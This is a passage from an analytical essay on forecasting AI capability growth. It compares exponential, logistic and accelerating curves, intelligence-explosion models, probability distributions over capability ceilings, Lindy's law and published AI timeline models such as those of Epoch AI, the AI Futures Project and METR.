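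Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this equation makes infinite growth look too easy, because it treats feedback as instantaneous. An AI system has to help design a successor, which developers must then train and deploy before the next round can begin. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date, however large the gains per round. Growth can still be faster than exponential.

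Ord shows that capability can become infinite by a finite date only if generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum. Large gains can't make up for slow generations. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite, even if every generation multiplies it enormously. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, a gain of only 1/n in each generation is enough.

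He illustrates the favourable case with a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers run on computers and work to make computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make a new chip, computers are 32 times as fast after four years and five doublings. From then on, speed grows exponentially, doubling every three months.

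Ord thinks a minimum like this is likely. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes AI better. Improving the initial training of a model takes months, and replacing the machines that make the most advanced chips takes decades.

He expects any ceiling to take effect later. Capability would first grow exponentially at the pace of human research. Its growth rate would then rise as AI shortened the research cycle, until the cycle could get no shorter. A second, much faster exponential would follow and eventually level off into a logistic curve. There are two limits, one on speed and one on level, and only the limit on level determines which thresholds capability crosses.

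An accelerating curve can hide its ceiling even better than a logistic does. Take p = 2 and add the logistic's brake:

dC/dt = kC²(1 − C/K)

The proportional growth rate, kC(1 − C/K), rises until capability C reaches half its ceiling K, so each doubling up to that point is faster than the last. Absolute speed keeps rising until capability reaches two-thirds of the ceiling. An analyst with data up to that inflection point would have seen almost only acceleration, yet capability could grow by only another 50%.

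A time horizon could reach infinity on a particular date, though. Ord notes that this would require only 100% reliability on the kinds of tasks METR uses, and that AI systems could still lack abilities those tasks don't test, such as creativity or learning from few examples.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates whether AI research could keep accelerating with no additional computing power or human researchers. In his model, AI has to become able to do a larger share of research tasks and also get more research done per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. Without the gains in efficiency, a fixed amount of compute is spread over more and more tasks. If AI becomes more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the ones that still need people limit the pace of research.

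For each kind, he estimates a return, which is the number of times it doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Acceleration sustains itself only if both returns are above 1. He estimates the first at 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and the second at 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. When he simulates outcomes by drawing from these uncertainties, acceleration sustains itself in 49% of the simulations. The second return is lower than the first in 80% of them. Published estimates of the progress behind the second return differ by a factor of ten.

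That 49% refers to the growth rate. Tadepalli models diminishing returns as ideas that get steadily harder to find. Under that assumption, AI technology still rises without limit in the other 51% of simulations, but more slowly than an exponential. It would therefore cross any threshold set on its level in every simulation. The share of research tasks that AI can do, by contrast, approaches 100% but never reaches it, even when growth explodes. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

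### A frontier set at 1

Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* does include a ceiling. It measures capability, x, on a scale where today's level is 0 and the frontier of the current research paradigm is X = 1. Its lower threshold, for artificial general intelligence, is at 0.5, and its upper one, for superintelligence, is at 0.8. Without feedback from AI to research, capability follows

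dx/dt = r(1 − x)²

so it reaches a level x after

T = x / [r(1 − x)]

That makes 1/r for the first threshold and 4/r for the second. With r set so that the first crossing takes 24 years, the second takes 96. Burtsev then adds feedback that takes half a year to have an effect and varies its strength:

| Strength of feedback | Years until x = 0.5 | Years until x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 96.0 |
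| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

Feedback greatly changes when capability crosses the thresholds but not whether it does, because both thresholds are set below the frontier. Every row in the table therefore had to end with both crossed. Burtsev is open about the thresholds being illustrative, but a reader who sees only the table could easily take it as evidence that superintelligence is inevitable.

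The crossing times depend heavily on where the frontier X is. Without feedback, capability grows as dx/dt = r(1 − x/X)² and reaches level x after x / [r(1 − x/X)] years. If the frontier is at 0.9, capability reaches 0.5 after 27 years instead of 24, but takes 173 years to reach 0.8. If the frontier is at 0.8 or lower, capability never reaches 0.8, however strong the feedback. If the frontier is at 2, capability reaches 0.5 after 16 years and 0.8 after 32.

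The model also shows why acceleration fades near a ceiling. Burtsev compares how much an improvement speeds up later research with how much harder it makes the next improvement. When the ratio of the first to the second is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. As capability approaches the frontier, each improvement becomes so much harder that the ratio falls towards zero.

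As in Ord's argument, the length of a cycle limits how fast gains can grow. If the ratio is 4 and a cycle takes half a year, an extra gain can at most quadruple every six months, however much money and compute developers put into research.

### Feedback that raises the ceiling

Burtsev treats the frontier as specific to one research paradigm. A new architecture or training method could move it outward, making room for another period of acceleration. AI research can therefore make crossings happen sooner by raising r, or raise K enough that capability will cross a threshold that was previously out of reach.

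A small extension of the logistic shows how much the second effect could do. Suppose that AI research raises the ceiling in proportion to capability:

dK/dt = sC

The ratio u = C/K then settles where capability and the ceiling grow equally fast, which means r(1 − u) = su. The solution is u = r/(r + s), and both grow at the rate rs/(r + s). Capability therefore grows exponentially without limit for any positive s, with a doubling time of ln 2/r + ln 2/s. If these two terms are 4 and 12 months, capability eventually doubles every 16 months and stays at 75% of the ceiling.

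Ceilings are unlikely to stay equally easy to raise. If they become harder to raise, capability grows more slowly than an exponential but can keep growing. As long as AI research can raise the ceiling a little at every level, K has no final value and capability eventually crosses every threshold. A threshold stays out of reach only if, at some level below it, research can't raise the ceiling any further.

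Ord's list of possible ceilings includes both movable and fixed ones. A better type of chip would raise the limit of silicon, and a better algorithm would raise the limit of neural networks, but no discovery would let an AI system predict a truly chaotic process indefinitely. The solar system's resources are finite, but a civilisation that spread into the galaxy could keep gaining resources, at best in proportion to the cube of time. This would allow slow growth for a very long time but would matter little this century.

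### An index that speeds up towards its maximum

A capability scale can have a maximum without progress slowing down near it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies how long an international agreement to pause AI development could last. It uses a capability index that runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Two things speed up progress along the index. Research capacity doubles every year as computing power grows. With the same capacity, research is also ten times as fast at the top of the index as at the bottom, because the AI systems doing it are better. At full speed, going from the bottom to the top takes 18 months.

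| Month | Capability index |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.29 |
| 15 | 0.50 |
| 17.7 | 0.90 |
| 18 | 1.00 |

By the end, the index is rising 28 times as fast as at the start. On a logistic curve, going from 50% to 90% of the ceiling takes as long as going from 10% to 50%, but here the first 40 points take nine months and the next 40 take less than three. A straight line from the start through the index's value at month 12 would reach 1 in month 41.

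Gan's index has a maximum of 1 because Gan defined it that way, and nothing in the equation slows capability growth as it approaches that value. In Burtsev's model, 1 represents the exhaustion of a research paradigm, and progress becomes very slow before reaching it. If a regulator set a threshold at 0.9, capability would take 216 years to reach it under Burtsev's equation without feedback, whereas under Gan's it would go from 0.9 to 1 in ten days.

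The 18-month figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the tenfold gain in research speed is Gan's assumption. Neither is evidence about how fast AI will improve. Gan also reports the main results for a 36-month transition.

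## Forecasting when the ceiling is unknown

Nobody knows how high the ceiling on AI capability is, but a forecaster can still estimate the chance of crossing a threshold by using a probability distribution for the ceiling, K, instead of a single value.

### A distribution over ceilings

If growth is logistic and the ceiling stays fixed, capability crosses the threshold D only if K is above it, so

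P(ever crosses) = P(K > D)

The growth rate r does not appear in this formula. It matters only for the chance of crossing by a particular date T. Let E = C₀e^(rT) be the level an exponential would reach by then. Setting the logistic solution equal to D at time T and solving for K gives the lowest ceiling that allows a crossing in time:

K* = D(E − C₀) / (E − D)

The chance of crossing by T is the chance that K is at least K*. If E is below D, the chance is zero, because a logistic curve grows no faster than the exponential, whatever its ceiling.

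Suppose that capability is 1 today and at first doubles every four months, and that the threshold is 100. A forecaster believes the ceiling K is between 2 and an upper bound U, and spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of K. A ceiling between 10 and 20 is then as likely as one between 100 and 200. The chance that capability ever crosses the threshold is the share of the logarithmic range above 100, or ln(U/100) / ln(U/2).

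| Upper bound on K | Crosses within 30 months | Within 36 months | Within 48 months | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24% | 34% | 37% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 52% | 54% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 64% | 69% | 70% | 70% |

With an eight-month doubling time, the same percentages would apply after 60, 72 and 96 months, and the last column would not change.

The upper bound determines whether the forecaster thinks a crossing is likely, but it isn't based on any data. All three bounds are equally compatible with a capability that is now 1 and has so far doubled every four months. To be 90% sure of a crossing, the forecaster would need an upper bound of about 2 × 10¹⁷.

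A forecaster who sets no upper bound U on the ceiling K in effect assumes that capability will cross the threshold, because the chance of crossing approaches 100% as U increases. The forecast also depends on whether the probability is spread evenly over K or over its logarithm. With U at 1,000, switching from the logarithm to K raises the chance of crossing from 37% to 90%, because nine-tenths of the numbers up to 1,000 are above the threshold of 100.

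### Reasons for an upper bound

Claude Mythos Preview's result puts any ceiling on METR's time horizon above about 16 hours. If a forecaster spreads the probability for the ceiling evenly on a logarithmic scale from 16 hours to a working year (2,000 hours), there is a 51% chance that the ceiling is above the 167-hour threshold. Extending the range to a 40-year career (80,000 hours) raises the chance to 72%.

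Physical limits give a less arbitrary bound. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that conventional computing could become about 6.5 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) more energy-efficient, and that chip production could grow by about 5 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth. Together, these would multiply computing power by roughly 300 billion. If the time horizon grows as computing power raised to the 0.454, the exponent Whitfill and colleagues estimated, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 2 million hours, and the chance of a ceiling above 167 hours would be 80%.

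That bound leaves out better algorithms, which could raise the horizon further. It also doesn't justify spreading the probability evenly across the ceilings below it. Someone who expects a shortage of data or money to stop progress first should put more weight on low ceilings, and could give a much lower chance of crossing the threshold while accepting the same physical limit.

### What new data can rule out

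New measurements make some ceilings less likely. In the example with a threshold of 100, an exponential reaches 16 after 16 months. Suppose that a measurement at that point gives 16, with an error as large as METR's for Claude Opus 4.5, and that the starting level and growth rate are known. The next table shows how probable that measurement is under each ceiling, compared with no ceiling.

| Ceiling K | Predicted level after 16 months | Relative probability of measuring 16 |
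|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 12.3 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 13.9 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.0 | 1.00 |

The measurement practically rules out a ceiling of 5 and makes one of 10 very unlikely. It gives almost no evidence about whether the ceiling is 100, which is just too low for a crossing, or a million.

Multiplying the original distribution by these relative probabilities gives the updated chance of crossing. It rises from 37% to 65% with an upper bound of 1,000, from 54% to 79% with a bound of 10,000, and from 70% to 88% with a bound of a million. The forecasts are now closer in percentage points, but the odds of crossing with the highest bound are still about four times the odds with the lowest, as they were before the measurement. Continued growth makes every forecaster more confident of a crossing but doesn't settle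 their disagreement about high ceilings. The upper bound loses most of its influence only when capability gets close to the threshold, because few possible ceilings then remain below the threshold.

### The age of the trend

Astral Codex Ten proposes that people who don't understand what drives a trend should by default expect it to continue for about as long as it already has, a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. The argument is that someone who comes across a process at a random moment is unlikely to have arrived just before it ends. A visitor to a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago, for example, shouldn't expect to see it erupt within the hour.

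In mathematical terms, the share of its life that the trend has completed is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the trend is now *a* years old, the chance that it lasts at least *y* more years is

a / (a + y)

Astral Codex Ten dates the current era of AI to 2019, which makes it seven years old in 2026. The chance that it lasts another two years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

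The result depends on the start date chosen for the trend. Astral Codex Ten calls its 2019 start date somewhat arbitrary and also mentions 2017. Jin and colleagues start their count of AI systems in 1950, while Korenblit's analysis of METR's data puts a break in early 2024.

| Trend began in | Age in 2026 (years) | Chance of ending within two years | Median end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 76 | 3% | 2102 |
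| 2017 | 9 | 18% | 2035 |
| 2019 | 7 | 22% | 2033 |
| 2024 | 2 | 50% | 2028 |

The formula also assumes a particular Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very large values. The chance of lasting another *y* years is [a/(a + y)]^α, and the 22% comes from setting α to 1. The median remaining life is then seven years, but the average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. Astral Codex Ten describes the seven years as both the median and the average. An average of seven years would require α = 2, which raises the chance of an end within two years to 40% and lowers the median to 2.9 years. The essay also raises the question of what a Pareto distribution could mean for AI.

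The rule gives a distribution over ceilings if we assume that capability grows exponentially until the trend ends and then stops. The chance of crossing a threshold is then a/(a + t), where a is the trend's age and t is the time the exponential takes to reach the threshold. In the example with a threshold of 100, t is 2.2 years, so a seven-year-old trend has a 76% chance of crossing. If capability doubled every eight months instead of every four, the chance would be 61%. The growth rate affects the chance of crossing because the rule gives probabilities for how long the trend lasts, and a faster trend gets further in the same time. The earlier result that the growth rate doesn't matter holds only if the forecaster's beliefs about the ceiling K don't depend on the growth rate r.

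A trend can end by speeding up as well as by levelling off. If growth since 2019 sped up in 2024, as Korenblit's fit suggests, the earlier trend ended then, and capability reached higher levels sooner. The 22% is therefore the chance of any change in the trend, so the chance of levelling off is lower.

The rule's main weakness is that it applies only to people who know nothing else. AI forecasters know how long chip factories take to build and how much electricity a training run needs. If the power for the largest run can't keep doubling every year beyond the mid-2030s, that limit is better evidence about growth in computing power after 2035 than the age of the trend. Astral Codex Ten agrees that understanding the process is the best way to forecast it, and offers the rule as a fallback for readers who don't trust the forecasters' models.

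The rule is also a reason to doubt very long extrapolations, since it gives a seven-year-old trend only a 19% chance of lasting another 30 years. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project uses the same rule to justify extending METR's trend for a few years, and says it would not confidently extend it for thirty. Its simulations run into the 2050s, but it warns that they become less reliable the further they go.

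### Which curve to use by default

The exponential is simpler than the sigmoid, and early data determine both of its parameters fairly well. Its defenders use it as a local model, to describe the next stretch of growth but not what happens later. Critics reply that readers see a line rising off the top of a chart and plan as if the growth will never end.

Extrapolating AI revenue shows why the critics' objection has merit. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* puts the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that pace, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. A year later it would be $410 trillion, several times world output. The AI Futures Project gives this method some weight, but acknowledges that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

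A sigmoid has the right long-run shape, since growth in any physical quantity ends. But it needs a ceiling, and curve-fitting software will estimate one even when the data contain no information about it. The failed fit to METR's horizons showed that the resulting forecast can be wrong within months. A forecaster who uses a sigmoid therefore needs a reason for the chosen ceiling, such as Hubbert's estimate of recoverable oil.

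A reasonable compromise is to use an exponential and state how long it should hold. If capability is 1 today and doubles every four months, the logistic stays within 10% of the exponential for 27 months with a ceiling of 1,000, 40 months with a ceiling of 10,000, and 67 months with a ceiling of a million. A forecaster who can only place the ceiling between 1,000 and a million can therefore still say that the exponential will hold for at least two years and probably not for six. The range is this narrow because the time depends only on the logarithm of the ceiling. These estimates assume a curve that slows late, however, and a Gompertz curve would depart from the exponential much sooner.

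Astral Codex Ten puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI will never reach some worrying level. They should either present a model of what will stop progress, including data-centre growth and better algorithms, or explain why their default isn't Lindy's law. This demand is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who is confident that AI will reach that level, because Lindy's law doesn't support that confidence either. In the example above, it gives a 24% chance that the trend ends before capability reaches the threshold.

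### Ceilings in published timeline models

Some published forecasts treat ceilings as unknown. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, built in 2023, forecasts when AI will become transformative, meaning that it changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Each simulation multiplies spending, hardware performance and algorithmic efficiency to get the effective compute available each year. AI becomes transformative when effective compute exceeds a required amount, which also varies between simulations.

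Spending and algorithms each have a limit drawn from a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The median limit on algorithmic progress is a gain of about 5 orders of magnitude. The limit on spending is a share of world output, with an 80% interval from 0.0137% to 1.46%. If *v* is the value without a limit and *l* is the limit, the model uses

l(1 − e^(−v/l))

This nearly equals *v* when *v* is small and levels off at *l* as *v* grows. The spending limit rises as the world economy grows, so it slows spending growth without fixing a final level.

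The model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The chance rises by only six points in the second half of the century because by then growth is slow in many of the simulations that have not crossed the threshold. Until January 2024, Epoch AI scaled the results so that the chance of arrival by 2100 was always 100%. Readers could therefore see when AI would cross the threshold if it did so by 2100, but not how likely it was to cross by then.

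The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will automate AI research, sets its ceiling just above its threshold. In its model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve as the logarithm of effective compute rises. By default, this share has a ceiling of 105%. A share above 100% is meaningless, but the extra five points guarantee that the curve reaches full automation. In its August 2026 update, the project defends a ceiling above 100% by arguing that, with a ceiling of exactly 100%, humans would stay better at some important coding tasks forever, which it considers unrealistic.

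Thomas Kwa made the opposite choice in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). His model has 8 parameters instead of 33, and its ceiling on the automated share of AI research is exactly 100%. AI never does all of the research in this model, so Kwa gives a date for 99% instead. He calls the 105% ceiling in AI Futures' model somewhat arbitrary. If the two logistic curves were otherwise identical, AI Futures' curve would reach full automation when Kwa's was at 95%. Raising the ceiling from 100% to 105% therefore gives full automation a definite date, even though the two curves describe almost the same progress.

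The ceiling matters less for the pace of research. Kwa assumes that automated tasks take practically no human time, so if AI does a share *f* of the tasks, human researchers get through the work

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. That is twice as fast at 50%, a hundred times at 99% and a thousand times at 99.9%. The share has a ceiling, but the speed-up has none. Each further tenfold speed-up requires about 30 to 16,000 times as much effective compute, given Kwa's range for how quickly automation responds to it.

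The AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate a similar quantity. In its simplest model, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates are a twofold speed-up today, a five-month doubling time for the speed-up minus 1, and a twentyfold speed-up at the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. These estimates put that milestone about 21 months away. Under Kwa's formula, the speed-up minus 1 equals f/(1 − f), which is the ratio of the used part of the ceiling to the unused part when the ceiling is 100%. As shown at the start, this ratio grows exponentially if f follows a logistic curve with that ceiling. With a ceiling of 105%, f/(1 − f) grows faster than exponentially, because f reaches 100% at a finite date.

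The AI Futures Project's model also includes a much higher ceiling, the limits of intelligence. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, these limits slow progress somewhat but usually have little effect on when AI reaches superintelligence. A logistic curve behaves this way when its ceiling is far above the threshold. But where to set the limits is a judgment, and their effect is small partly because they are set high.

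Assumptions about growth have a much larger effect on the dates. With Kokotajlo's settings from December 2025, the model's date for automated coding was 2029 if the time horizon grew faster than exponentially and 2034 if it grew exponentially. With a four-month doubling time, exponential growth gave 2030. METR reports that varying one parameter, which controls how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last, can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

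Kwa thinks that superhuman AI researchers will arrive before 2036 in any reasonable model, provided that nobody deliberately slows AI down and progress doesn't hit a wall. By a wall, he means roughly that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and developers run out of useful things to spend money on. His forecast therefore assumes that there is no low ceiling, and his model doesn't estimate the probability of one. The AI Futures forecasters allow for some of this by adjusting their model's output. Brendan, one of the three, lowers the chance of automated coding by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, mainly to allow for factors the model might have missed. Readers can't tell how much of the remaining 20% is the chance that automated coding arrives later and how much is the chance that it never arrives.

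### What a forecast should state

A forecast about a threshold should give the ratio K/D, because whether a logistic crosses depends on nothing else. If the ceiling is uncertain, the forecast should include several values of it and the weight on each. For the 167-hour threshold, a forecaster who started from Claude Opus 4.6 and used the range from 16 to 80,000 hours could report the following:

| Ceiling as a multiple of the threshold | Weight | Crossing time from February 2026, with a four-month doubling time |
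|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 28% | Never |
| 1 to 2.4 | 10% | More than 18 months |
| Above 2.4 | 62% | 15 to 18 months |

A reader who disagrees about the ceiling can change the weights without redoing the rest. A single median date would have hidden the 28%.

In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, Runchey asks forecasters to say in advance which observations would make them abandon their model. He complains that METR commits to an exponential and a doubling time but doesn't say what result would make it abandon the exponential rather than adjust the doubling time. He has a point, because when Claude Opus 4.6 scored nearly three times what METR's original trend predicted, analysts could keep the exponential and switch to the faster doubling time since 2023.

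As an alternative, Runchey suggests the log-periodic power law, the bubble model that nearly tied with three S-curves in Jin and colleagues' comparison. It predicts a critical date, so it fails if that date passes without a change. It also predicts accelerating growth with pauses that come progressively closer together, which analysts could check before then. But the model has seven parameters, and Runchey concedes that METR's series is too short to estimate them reliably. Analysts could also refit the critical date after it passed, as they can refit a doubling time.

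A forecaster can also set a failure condition for an exponential, such as dropping the curve if the best system's horizon is less than half the predicted value. Growth from 12 hours in February 2026 with a four-month doubling time implies 96 hours in February 2027 and 272 hours in August 2027. If growth instead followed a logistic with a ceiling of 160 hours, the horizon would be 63 hours in February 2027, still more than half the prediction, so the test would not yet detect the ceiling. By August it would be 104 hours, less than half the prediction, and the forecaster would have to give up the exponential, provided METR could measure horizons that long. A forecast of a ceiling has a simpler failure condition, which is one reliable measurement above the ceiling.

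Forecasters can then score rival curves on results published after the curves were fitted. They should measure errors in logarithms, for the reasons given earlier, and use systems tested on the same tasks. If forecasters also assign probabilities across a range of results, they can be scored on the probability they gave the actual result, which penalises false confidence as well as bad central estimates.

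In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would expect AI milestones sooner if benchmark trends kept their pace, and that he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the group had graded its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that progress was at roughly 70–90% of the predicted speed. That figure depends on which measures the group includes, and it revised one of them after the fact, lowering its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began.
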